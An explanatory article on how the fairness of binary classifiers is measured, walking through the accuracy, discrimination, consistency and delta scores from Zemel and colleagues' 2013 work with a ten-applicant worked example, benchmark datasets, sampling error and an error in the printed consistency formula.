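# Discrimination, consistency and delta: measuring how fair a classifier is

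## What a fair classifier is judged on

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier uses two classes, such as whether a bank grants or refuses a loan, or whether or not a patient will need a hospital bed next year. Most classifiers now come from machine learning. An analyst fits a model to records of past cases, each with its features (such as income, savings and length of employment) and the outcome recorded later, and uses the model to predict the outcomes of new cases. Researchers in fair classification study whether the resulting decisions treat groups and individuals properly, and how to build models whose decisions do.

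Researchers often judge a fair classifier by four numbers. Accuracy measures how often the classifier is right. A discrimination score compares how two groups fare, a consistency score compares the classifier's decision about each person with its decisions about similar people, and delta is accuracy minus the discrimination score. Zemel, Wu and colleagues put this set together in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) to test their own method, and other researchers have since reused it.

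### Outcomes, predictions and accuracy

The recorded outcome is what happened according to the data, such as whether a borrower repaid. By convention, 1 stands for the positive outcome and 0 for the negative one. A positive outcome is not always welcome. It usually is for a lender, but in one of the datasets below it is a stay in hospital.

A classifier's prediction can be a hard decision, which is yes or no (1 or 0), or a soft score, which is a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for a borrower who will very likely repay. A lender can turn soft scores into hard decisions by choosing a threshold, often 0.5.

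Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded outcome. Zemel and colleagues compute it as

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σ |yₙ − ŷₙ|

where N is the number of people, yₙ the recorded outcome of person n and ŷₙ the prediction for that person. With hard decisions each term in the sum is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss, so the formula gives exactly the share of hits. With soft scores it gives partial credit. A borrower who repays and had a score of 0.8 adds 0.8 of a hit, although a threshold at 0.5 would have turned the same prediction into a full one. One model can therefore have two different accuracies, depending on whether the evaluator applied a threshold first.

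A highly accurate classifier matches the recorded labels, which may themselves be the product of prejudice. Zemel and colleagues point out that systems that learn from historical data inherit past biases.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not unduly depend. It divides people into a protected and an unprotected group. Deleting the attribute from the data does little to prevent discrimination, because other features carry much of the same information. ZIP codes are the usual example. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found them to be a proxy for race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding. It mentions a study that used the stated preferences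 of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own entry would have hidden very little.

Deleting every correlated feature as well may drastically reduce what the data can predict, as Le Quy and colleagues note. Deletion can also hurt people it should protect. In data from COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, women reoffend less often than men with the same score, according to course notes from the University of Toronto. A score that ignores sex therefore overstates a woman's risk.

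So somebody has to state what a fair result would be and check the decisions against it, because inspecting the list of features is not enough. Zemel and colleagues name two goals. The group goal, statistical parity, is that both groups receive positive predictions at equal rates. For example, if the bank approves 40% of men, it should also approve 40% of women. The individual goal is that people who are similar for the purposes of the task should be treated similarly, whichever group they belong to.

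Neither goal guarantees the other. Zemel and colleagues describe an employer who interviews equal proportions of both groups but deliberately picks unqualified candidates from the protected group, expecting them to fail. The interview rates match, but the qualified candidates who were passed over are treated unfairly. Conversely, a bank can treat similar applicants alike and still approve far fewer members of one group, if the groups differ in the features that count as relevant. A classifier can also meet both goals by refusing everyone, but it would be useless. Dwork and colleagues make the same observation about their own, stricter version of the individual goal, which is always satisfied by a classifier that treats everyone the same. A classifier therefore has to be measured on usefulness as well as fairness.

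### An impartial party and a vendor

The 2013 evaluation assumes a division of labour that Zemel and colleagues took from Dwork and colleagues. An impartial party concerned with fairness, perhaps a regulator, recodes the data on individuals into a new representation. A vendor, such as a bank or an advertiser, then receives only the recoded data and builds whatever classifier suits its business. Dwork and colleagues give an example from online advertising, in which a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show them. Under their proposal, the network would have to meet a fairness condition when sorting visitors, and Capital One could use the result however it liked.

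This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to trust the vendor. In their lecture slides *Approaches to Fair Classification*, Pitassi and Zemel (2019) assume a vendor who is unknown, untrusted and impossible to audit. They later distinguish an indifferent vendor, who cares only about utility, from a malicious one, who discriminates without regard to utility. One recoding can also serve several vendors, or several decisions by the same vendor.

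Whoever proposes such a recoding has to show the vendor whether the recoded data still predict the outcome, and show the impartial party how the vendor's decisions treat groups and individuals. Zemel and colleagues measure prediction by accuracy, the treatment of groups by a discrimination score, and the treatment of individuals by a consistency score. Earlier work on fair classifiers had already used accuracy and discrimination, but they defined the consistency score themselves. They use delta to tune the settings of their method and its rivals, because choosing the best setting requires a single number to maximise.

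The method, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), recodes people using prototypes, which are artificial data points placed among the real ones. It replaces each person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. Each prototype also has a value between 0 and 1. The prediction for a person is a soft score, the average of these values weighted by that person's probabilities. Training adjusts the prototypes and their values to minimise a sum of three penalties, L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y, where the weights A_z, A_x and A_y set the trade-off. L_z adds up the differences between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, L_x is the error in reconstructing the original records from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the recorded outcome. Because predictions are linear in the probabilities, if L_z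 is zero on some set of people, the two groups' average predictions on that set are also equal.

### Three datasets

Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with other methods on three datasets, which *Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2017) called "now-standard" four years later. For each dataset, the share of the majority class (the more common outcome) is a useful baseline because it equals the accuracy of the best constant classifier, a rule that gives everyone the same prediction. A model that makes hard decisions and falls below this baseline is less accurate than a rule that ignores all information about the applicants.

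The German credit dataset describes 1,000 bank account holders by 20 features and labels 700 of them good credit risks and 300 bad, so the majority share is 70%. The protected attribute is age, for which studies usually draw the line at 25. By Le Quy and colleagues' count, the base rate, which is the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive (here a good credit risk), is 57.9% for the 190 people aged 25 or under and 72.8% for the 810 older ones. These figures do not describe German borrowers at large. According to the description of *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the data date from 1973 to 1975 and heavily oversample bad credits, and the widely used version contains severe coding errors.

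Adult income is an extract from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict from 14 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. Zemel and colleagues used the 45,222 of 48,842 records that have no missing values. According to the original documentation, copied in the *uci census codebook*, 75.22% of the people in these records earn $50,000 or less. The majority outcome here is negative, so the best constant classifier predicts a low income for everybody.

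Heritage Health is by far the largest dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that it comes from a 2011 competition whose sponsors wanted to reduce avoidable hospital admissions. Entrants had to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital over the following year. Zemel and colleagues simplified this to whether the patient would spend any days in hospital. They had 147,473 patients and split them into those over 65 and the rest. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues reused the same data and splits in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) and reported that only 15% of patients were admitted, so the majority class makes up about 85%. The reported number of features differs between sources: 1,157 in the 2013 paper, 149 in Raff and colleagues, and 139 in Pitassi and Zemel's slides. This discrepancy matters for the consistency score because the features determine which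 patients count as similar.

These majority shares are the benchmark for hard decisions, but soft scores need a different one. A model that gave all 1,000 people in German credit the same probability of 0.7 would have an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by the 2013 formula, and of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.5.

All three datasets remain in use, but not always for the same test, so two results on Adult, for example, may not be comparable. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) uses German credit, Adult and a health dataset of 184,308 records in which the protected group is people over 60. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses Adult and Heritage Health, but its protected attribute for Heritage Health is gender, and it predicts the Charlson index, a measure of how many other illnesses a patient has. Even Louizos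 and colleagues name gender as the protected attribute for German credit and age for Adult, the reverse of the 2013 pairing.

### A cohort of ten

Nobody can check a score on 147,473 patients by hand, so this example uses ten invented loan applicants. Each has a different credit score from 1 to 10, which also serves as the applicant's name. The unprotected group consists of applicants 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and the protected group of 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Applicants 10, 9, 8 and 7 repay their loans and the other six do not, so the base rate, the share who repay, is three in five for the unprotected group and one in five for the protected group. If the lender deleted the group label, the remaining credit scores would still differ by group, averaging 7.4 in the unprotected group and 3.6 in the protected one.

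The lender considers four rules, all of which produce hard decisions.

| Rule | Approves | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 10, 9, 8, 7 | none | 1.0 |
| Group cut-offs | 10, 9, 7, 5 | refuses 8, approves 5 | 0.8 |
| Refuse everyone | nobody | refuses 10, 9, 8, 7 | 0.6 |
| Least qualified added | 10, 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 | approves 2 and 1 | 0.8 |

*One cut-off* approves everyone with a score of 7 or more and ignores groups. It makes no mistakes because all the people who repay happen to score 7 or more, but no real lender should expect that. *Group cut-offs* sets a separate line for each group and approves the best two applicants in each. *Refuse everyone* is a constant classifier, and its accuracy of 0.6 is the majority class's share of the cohort. *Least qualified added* approves everyone that *One cut-off* approves, plus the two weakest applicants, both from the protected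 group. This is similar to the employer who interviews candidates expecting them to fail.

Group cut-offs and least qualified added have the same accuracy, but the first refuses one good customer and accepts one bad one, while the second accepts two bad ones. Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, though a lender would hardly see them as equal. For this reason, the documentation for German credit, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, prescribes a cost matrix in which accepting a bad customer counts five times as much as refusing a good one.

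## How the discrimination score compares groups

Accuracy compares predictions with recorded outcomes and takes no account of groups. The discrimination score compares the predictions for two groups and takes no account of outcomes. Zemel and colleagues, who label it yDiscrim, compute it as

discrimination score = | (1/N₁) Σ₁ ŷₙ − (1/N₀) Σ₀ ŷₙ |

where Σ₁ adds up the predictions for the N₁ members of the protected group, and Σ₀ the predictions for the N₀ members of the unprotected group. With hard decisions, each average is the share of the group that gets a yes, so the score is the gap between two approval rates. It runs from 0, which is statistical parity, to 1, where everyone in one group gets a yes and everyone in the other a no.

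In the cohort of ten, *One cut-off* approves three of the five unprotected applicants and one of the five protected ones, so its discrimination score is |0.2 − 0.6| = 0.4. The other three rules all score 0, the best possible, because they approve the same number in each group: two under *Group cut-offs*, none under *Refuse everyone* and three under *Least qualified added*. *One cut-off* has the worst score even though it is the only rule that makes no mistakes. A classifier that always matches the recorded outcome reproduces the base rates, so its score is the gap between them. In German credit that gap is 0.149.

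The score goes back to Kamiran and Calders (2009) and Calders and Verwer (2010). According to Zemel and colleagues, Kamiran and Calders tried to remove discrimination by "massaging" the training data. They ranked the training examples with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model. Then they took the highest-ranked members of the protected group with negative labels and changed just enough of those labels to positive to equalise the two groups' shares of positive labels. In the cohort, with the credit score as the ranking, applicants 5 and 3 would be recorded as having repaid, which brings both groups to three in five. A classifier trained on the new labels should then approve the groups at similar rates, if the equality carries over to new applicants. Zemel and colleagues place Calders and Verwer among the researchers who instead leave the labels alone and add a penalty for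 discrimination to the training objective.

### Difference or ratio

Another way to compare two rates is to divide one by the other. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) gives the usual form, in which the protected group's rate divided by the unprotected group's rate must be at least 0.8. Computer scientists call this test "disparate impact" or the 80% rule. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation. Under that rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

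The difference between two groups' rates can be small even when their ratio is far from 1. A bank that approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other has a discrimination score of 0.01, and so does a bank that approves 52% and 51%. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.98. Applicants from the favoured group are twice as likely to get a loan at the first bank, but have almost the same chance as other applicants at the second. Since the score can never exceed the higher of the two rates, it is always small when positive predictions are rare in both groups. A model for Heritage Health that predicted a hospital stay for 5% of one age group and for nobody in the other would score only 0.05.

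The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The bank that approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other has an approval ratio of 2, but it refuses 98% and 99%, a ratio of 0.99. The difference is 0.01 either way. For Refuse everyone, the ratio of approval rates is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. The difference is also easy to convert into numbers of people, since a score of 0.01 means one extra approval per hundred applicants. Reporting both underlying rates lets readers calculate whichever comparison they prefer.

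The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and has never been a full legal test. The next sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows smaller differences to count as adverse impact too. The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its standing has weakened a good deal in 2026. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the Justice Department, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed all references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

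The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines had reached the White House for review. Private employers still have reason to watch the ratio. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick points out that the June opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. In research on classifiers, 0.8 is best treated as a convention, because it was written for hiring and promotion and nothing about it makes it the right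 threshold for loans or hospital stays.

### Soft scores can hide a gap

The 2013 formula accepts soft scores, such as LFR's, as well as hard decisions. This matters more for discrimination than for accuracy, because two groups can have the same average score even when their scores are spread differently. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.45, and gives half of the other group 0.9 and the rest 0. Both groups average 0.45, so the discrimination score is 0. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it approves nobody in the first group and half of the second, so the discrimination score of these decisions is 0.5.

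The soft discrimination score can also be above zero when both groups get the same decisions. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.6, the soft score is 0.3, even though a threshold of 0.5 approves everyone.

A soft score of 0 guarantees equal treatment of the groups if the lender decides by lottery, so that an applicant with a score of 0.45 has a 45% chance of a loan, but few lenders would do that. The same limit applies to LFR's guarantee that equal average probabilities on the prototypes produce equal average predictions. The guarantee doesn't cover the decisions a vendor makes by applying a threshold to those predictions.

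Averages are misleading here because gaps at different thresholds cancel. A group's average soft score equals its approval rate averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, so the difference between two groups' averages is the average gap between their approval rates. In the lender's example, at any threshold below 0.45 the lender approves all of the first group and half of the second, so the first group's approval rate is 0.5 higher. Between 0.45 and 0.9, the lender approves none of the first group and still half of the second, so the first group's rate is 0.5 lower. The two ranges are equally long, so the difference between the averages is zero.

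Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, avoid this cancellation with a variant that computes the discrimination score of the hard decisions at a series of thresholds and reports the area under the resulting curve. The score is an absolute value at every threshold, so gaps in opposite directions add up. In the lender's example, the gap is 0.5 at every threshold up to 0.9 and 0 above that, so the area is 0.45, whereas the soft score was 0.

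Cerrato and colleagues warn that high discrimination at particular thresholds may still be "averaged away" in the area. If everyone in one group scores 0.48 and everyone in the other scores 0.52, the groups differ only at thresholds between those values, and the area is just 0.04. But a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. To guard against this, Cerrato and colleagues also plotted accuracy and discrimination at 20 thresholds, although they used the area to choose their models' settings. The area suits a model with no fixed threshold, but once a lender has chosen one, the relevant measure is the discrimination score of the actual decisions.

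### More than two groups

The formula compares exactly two groups. This works for sex, which the Adult dataset records as two categories, but race has more than two, and age is a number that has to be split into two groups before the formula applies. Raff and colleagues extended the score to numeric features and features with more than two categories, partly because they wanted to test their method with each feature in the data as the protected one.

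For k groups, they compare each group's average prediction with the average for everybody:

k-group score = (2/k) Σᵢ | overall average − average of group i |

With two groups, this gives the original score. The overall average lies between the two group averages, so its distances from them add up to the gap between the two, and the factor 2/k is 1.

With more than two groups, the score depends on how the disadvantage is spread across them. If three of four equal-sized groups have an approval rate of 0.5 and the fourth has a rate of 0.1, the overall rate is 0.4. Three groups differ from it by 0.1 and one by 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Multiplying by 2/4 gives a score of 0.3, while the largest gap between any two groups is 0.4. The score shrinks further if more groups share the higher rate. With nine equal-sized groups at 0.5 and one at 0.1, it falls to about 0.14, although the disadvantaged group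 is no better off.

For a continuous attribute such as age, Raff and colleagues try every possible dividing line, compute the two-group score for each, and keep the largest. (Their formula uses "arg max", which would return the dividing line, but the text makes clear that they mean the maximum score.) The result is at least as high as the score at any line chosen in advance, such as 65 in Heritage Health, so an analyst cannot hide a gap by choosing a convenient age. However, the formula sets no minimum group size, so one decision can create a large gap. If a lender refuses its single oldest applicant and approves half of the rest, the line just below that applicant's age gives a gap of 0.5.

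The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined, as when an analyst looks at women of a particular race. Ten such groups have 45 pairwise gaps between them, and anyone who wants a single number must choose how to combine them. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) distinguish the base metric, the rate measured in each group, from the meta-metric, the method of turning all the rates into one score. They find that most earlier work on intersecting groups takes the worst gap by default and does not discuss alternatives.

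In their terms, the k-group score of Raff and colleagues is a rescaled sum of distances from the mean. The example above shows that the choice of meta-metric matters. The table compares that example with a case in which two of the four groups have the low rate.

| Approval rates of four equal groups | k-group score | Largest gap between two groups | Largest distance from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
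| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The case with one isolated group is fairer than the other under the k-group score but less fair under the largest distance from the overall rate. The two cases tie under the largest gap.

Monnier and colleagues also found such reversals in real models. They trained seven standard classifiers on Adult and divided people into ten groups by sex and race. Their base metric was the share of high earners the model correctly identified. Each model was the fairest under at least one meta-metric. A support vector classifier ranked first by the largest pairwise gap and last by the share of gaps above a set tolerance. Simulations suggest that disagreement grows with the number of groups. On 1,000 randomly drawn sets of rates, the rank correlation between pairs of meta-metrics (1 means identical rankings) ranged from 0.73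 to 0.87 for four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 for eight.

They advise deciding first which pattern of disadvantage would be worst in the setting, then choosing the meta-metric accordingly. This is sound, but someone could still pick the meta-metric that makes a favoured model look good. Fixing the choice before seeing the results would prevent that.

### Outcomes, individuals and direction

Even with two groups and hard decisions, the discrimination score discards a lot of information. It takes the absolute value of the gap, so it doesn't show which group was approved less often. A rule that approved one unprotected applicant and three protected ones would score 0.4, the same as One cut-off.

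The formula also counts approvals within a group regardless of who receives them. Least qualified added approves applicants 7, 2 and 1 from the protected group. If it approved 7, 5 and 3 instead, its score would still be 0.

The recorded outcomes do not appear in the formula at all, so it cannot distinguish a gap that follows from different repayment rates from one that follows from prejudice. Two widely used alternatives bring the outcomes in. Bian and You trace both to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). Equal opportunity requires that, among people whose recorded outcome is positive, both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The measure is the gap

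| P(ŷ = 1 given protected, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 given unprotected, y = 1) |

Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also requires that people whose recorded outcome is negative have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups. For a lender, equal opportunity means that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. Under equalized odds, this must also be true of applicants who will default.

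Those who repay in the cohort are 10, 9 and 8 in the unprotected group and only 7 in the protected group. The four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Discrimination score | Gap among those who repay | Gap among those who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Group cut-offs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least qualified added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"One cut-off" has the worst discrimination score of the four classifiers but satisfies equalized odds. "Group cut-offs" has parity but violates equal opportunity, to the disadvantage of the unprotected group. It approves two of the three good customers in that group and the only good customer in the protected group. "Least qualified added" satisfies both parity and equal opportunity. It fails only equalized odds, because it approves two of the four defaulters in the protected group and neither of the two in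 the unprotected group. "Refuse everyone" passes every test, as all constant classifiers do.

The choice between the discrimination score and an outcome-based measure depends mostly on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Someone who trusts them will see nothing wrong with One cut-off, because it lends to exactly the applicants who will repay and its unequal approval rates reflect unequal repayment. Equalising the rates means refusing applicant 8, who would have repaid, and lending to applicant 5, who will default. Zemel and colleagues concede part of this point in their closing discussion, noting that the predicted outcome, such as success at university, may really be related to group membership. Their method could then aim for a fixed, unequal proportion of positive predictions, but they regard that as a quota and would prefer a more general framework that forces neither equality nor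 quotas.

A defender of parity replies that the recorded outcome is often part of the injustice. If employers in 1994 paid women less for the same work, that reduced the number of women in Adult who earned over $50,000. A classifier that reproduced the recorded incomes perfectly would then satisfy equalized odds while passing the unfairness on. Loan data, by contrast, have no outcomes for the applicants a lender turned away, because it never learns whether they would have repaid, and those applicants may have been rejected because of past prejudice.

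Monnier and colleagues give examples of how the purpose can determine which measure to use. For Adult, they suggest statistical parity if the aim is to identify broad and persistent inequalities in income. For COMPAS, where the worry is that people go to prison wrongly, they suggest comparing false positives, the part of equalized odds that concerns people with a negative outcome. They don't defend either aim. For the cohort of ten, the outcome-based measures are more suitable because the repayment record is complete and correct by construction, which is rarely true of real lenders' records.

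### Sampling error

A discrimination score computed on a test set is an estimate, and in small groups it can be a poor one. For hard decisions, the standard error of the difference between two approval rates is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/N₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/N₀ )

where p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' approval rates. Suppose a test set contains 50 protected and 150 unprotected people, and the classifier approves about 70% of each. The smaller group contributes 0.21/50 = 0.0042 and the larger one 0.21/150 = 0.0014. Their sum is 0.0056, and its square root is about 0.075.

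So even if the classifier approves both groups at the same rate in the population, the rates in test sets like this one will differ by more than 0.075 about a third of the time, and by more than 0.15 about one time in twenty. Because the score is an absolute value, chance differences in either direction raise it, and such a classifier would score about 0.06 on average. A measured score of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, and a score of 0 is weak evidence that there is none.

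German credit is small enough for sampling error to matter. Raff and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation where a dataset had no separate test set, so every record was tested once. Even with all 1,000 people, of whom 190 are 25 or younger, the standard error at approval rates near 0.7 is about 0.037. The error is much smaller for Heritage Health, which has larger groups, because it shrinks with the square root of the group sizes. Groups of 5,000 and 15,000 would reduce the error from 0.075 to 0.0075. Averages of soft scores usually fluctuate less than approval rates, which makes a soft discrimination score more stable, but this doesn't help if the lender then applies a threshold.

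The refinements described above tend to make the problem worse. Equal opportunity uses only people with a positive outcome. If those are 70% of each group in the test set of 200, the comparison is between 35 people and 105, and the standard error rises to about 0.09. In the cohort of ten, only one protected applicant repays, so that group's rate can only be 0 or 1. Taking the largest of many gaps, whether across 45 pairs of groups or every possible age line, tends to select the gap that chance has inflated most. Monnier and colleagues mention weighting groups by size as one way to reduce the influence of noisy estimates from small samples. They add that analysts often want to give small groups extra weight instead, because their members may be the most vulnerable to discrimination.

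## How the consistency score compares similar people

The consistency score compares the classifier's decision for each person with its decisions for the people whose records are most similar, regardless of group. Like the discrimination score, it does not use the recorded outcomes. If a bank refuses an applicant but approves others with nearly identical records, the score falls.

### From records to a score

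The analyst first decides which features count, puts them on comparable scales and chooses a distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two records. For each person, the analyst finds the k nearest neighbours, averages their predictions and takes the gap between that average and the person's own prediction. Subtracting the average gap from one gives the score:

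consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ | ŷₙ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

The inner sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of person n. A score of 1 means everyone's prediction equals the average for their neighbours. Some researchers reverse the scale by dropping the "one minus", so that lower is better, as in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026).

The consistency score measures distances between the original records, even when the classifier works on recoded data. Zemel and colleagues wanted to know whether LFR treats similar inputs similarly. If they had measured distance after the recoding, two very different people would have counted as similar whenever the method moved them to the same point.

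In the cohort of ten, the only feature is the credit score, so with k = 2 most applicants' neighbours are the people one point above and one point below. The exceptions are applicant 10, whose neighbours are 9 and 8, and applicant 1, whose neighbours are 2 and 3. *Group cut-offs*, which approves 10, 9, 7 and 5, produces these gaps:

| Applicant | Decision | Neighbours | Neighbours' average | Gap |
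|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 9, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 8, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 7, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 5.5, so the average is 0.55 and the consistency score is 0.45. Applicants 5 to 8 account for 4 of the 5.5, because the decision alternates from one of them to the next. The average doesn't show this concentration, but *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) writes the measure as one minus the gap for each individual, which would show it.

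*One cut-off* scores 0.9. Its only gaps are 0.5 each for applicants 7 and 6, who are on either side of the cut-off. *Refuse everyone* scores 1.0. *Least qualified added* scores 0.75 because it has a second boundary, between applicants 3 and 2. If the lender approved 5 and 3 instead of 2 and 1, the consistency score would drop to 0.45, even though 5 and 3 have better credit scores, because each of them sits between two people the lender refuses.

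Looking only at neighbours also saves computation. Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition for individual fairness limits the difference in treatment between any two people in proportion to their distance. In Heritage Health, that condition applies to about 10.9 billion pairs of patients. With k = 5, the consistency score uses about 737,000 comparisons, although finding the neighbours also takes computation.

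### Situation testing

*k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) used nearest neighbours to look for discrimination two years before the LFR paper. Situation testing is a method for gathering legal evidence in which testers who differ only in a protected characteristic apply for the same job or flat. The k-NN version compares people in existing records instead. For each person, it finds the nearest neighbours inside the protected group and those outside it. If the two sets were treated significantly differently, it labels the person as discriminated against.

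To discover discrimination, they train a classifier on these labels and use it to describe the kinds of people affected. To prevent it, they change the decisions recorded for the labelled people before training a new decision model, much as Kamiran and Calders changed labels to equalise the groups.

Applicant 6, who belongs to the unprotected group, shows how situation testing differs from the consistency score. Under *Group cut-offs*, the lender refuses the two nearest applicants from the same group, 8 and 4, and approves the two nearest from the protected group, 7 and 5. Situation testing finds the largest possible difference, and the consistency score also gives applicant 6 a gap of 1. Under *One cut-off*, the lender approves one of the two neighbours in each group (8 and 7), so situation testing finds no difference. The consistency score still records a gap of 0.5 because applicant 6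 is next to the cut-off. Situation testing is therefore suited to cases where someone suspects that group membership changed the decision, while the consistency score picks up uneven treatment from any cause.

Alvarez and Ruggieri extend the older method in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. They look for individual discrimination in a set of classifier decisions by asking what the model would have decided if the complainant's protected status had been different.

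### The error in the 2013 formula

The formula that Zemel and colleagues printed is different from the one above:

1 − (1/(N·k)) Σₙ | ŷₙ − Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

The incorrect formula compares one person's prediction with the sum of the k neighbours' predictions, then divides the difference by k. If k = 5 and a bank approves everyone, the difference for each person is |1 − 5| = 4. Dividing by 5 gives 0.8, so the bank's score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A bank that refuses everyone scores 1. Both banks treat everyone identically, and the correct formula gives both a score of 1.

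For hard decisions, the error affects only people with a positive prediction. A refused applicant with three approved neighbours out of five has a gap of 3/5 under either formula. For an approved applicant, the printed formula gives a gap of 0.8 instead of 0 when all five neighbours are approved, and 0.2 instead of 1 when all five are refused. In the cohort, with k = 2, it gives approving everyone a score of 0.5, lower than the 0.65 for Group cut-offs.

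Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, a later method for learning fair representations, mention in a footnote that their version differs from the original "by fixing a minor bug in the formula". The bug can change the score substantially. With k = 10, the value they used, the original formula would give a bank that approved everyone a score of 0.1. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) still printed the uncorrected formula in *A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning*.

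A printed error doesn't prove that the results are wrong, because the code may differ from the text. One check needs only the published numbers. Under the printed formula, each person's difference is at least the neighbours' sum minus the person's own prediction. If people with positive predictions turn up as neighbours about as often as everyone else, it follows that

printed score ≤ 1 − m·(k − 1)/k

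where m is the average prediction. On German credit, for example, a model with an average prediction of 0.7 could not score above about 0.44 with k = 5.

The results of Zhao and colleagues exceed this limit. On one of their datasets, the task is to predict whether a US community is in the top half of its state for violent crime, so about half the labels are positive. With 20 training examples per task, their method has an accuracy of 85.7% and a consistency of 0.965. A classifier that is wrong 14.3% of the time must predict positive for at least about 36% of these communities. Under the printed formula, its consistency could then be at most about 0.82 with k = 2, and less with more neighbours. So their code almost certainly computed something other than the formula in their paper.

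AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python library of fairness measures, is a clearer case because its code is public. In version 0.2.3, the documentation for the consistency function gives the sum of the neighbours' labels, but the code takes their mean, so anyone who computed the score with that function used the correct formula. The library also has a newer function that follows the conventions of the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its documentation still showed the sum in version 0.3.0, but shows the mean in version 0.4.0 and in the latest documentation. Given the older code, this change looks like a correction to the description rather than to the calculation, and it is not evidence that published results were wrong.

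### Two ways to correct it

The repaired formulas come in two forms. AIF360 measures the gap between a person's prediction and the mean of the neighbours' predictions. Lahoti and colleagues and the Python library fairdo measure the gap to each neighbour's prediction separately and average those gaps.

The two forms give the same result for hard decisions. If a bank approves an applicant and three of the applicant's five neighbours, the gap to the mean is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and the five separate gaps (0, 0, 0, 1 and 1) also average 0.4. The forms can differ for soft scores, because neighbours' scores above and below the person's own can cancel out in the mean. A person with a score of 0.5 and neighbours at 0 and 1 has a gap to the mean of 0, but the separate gaps average 0.5. Averaging the separate gaps never gives a higher consistency score than using the gap to the mean.

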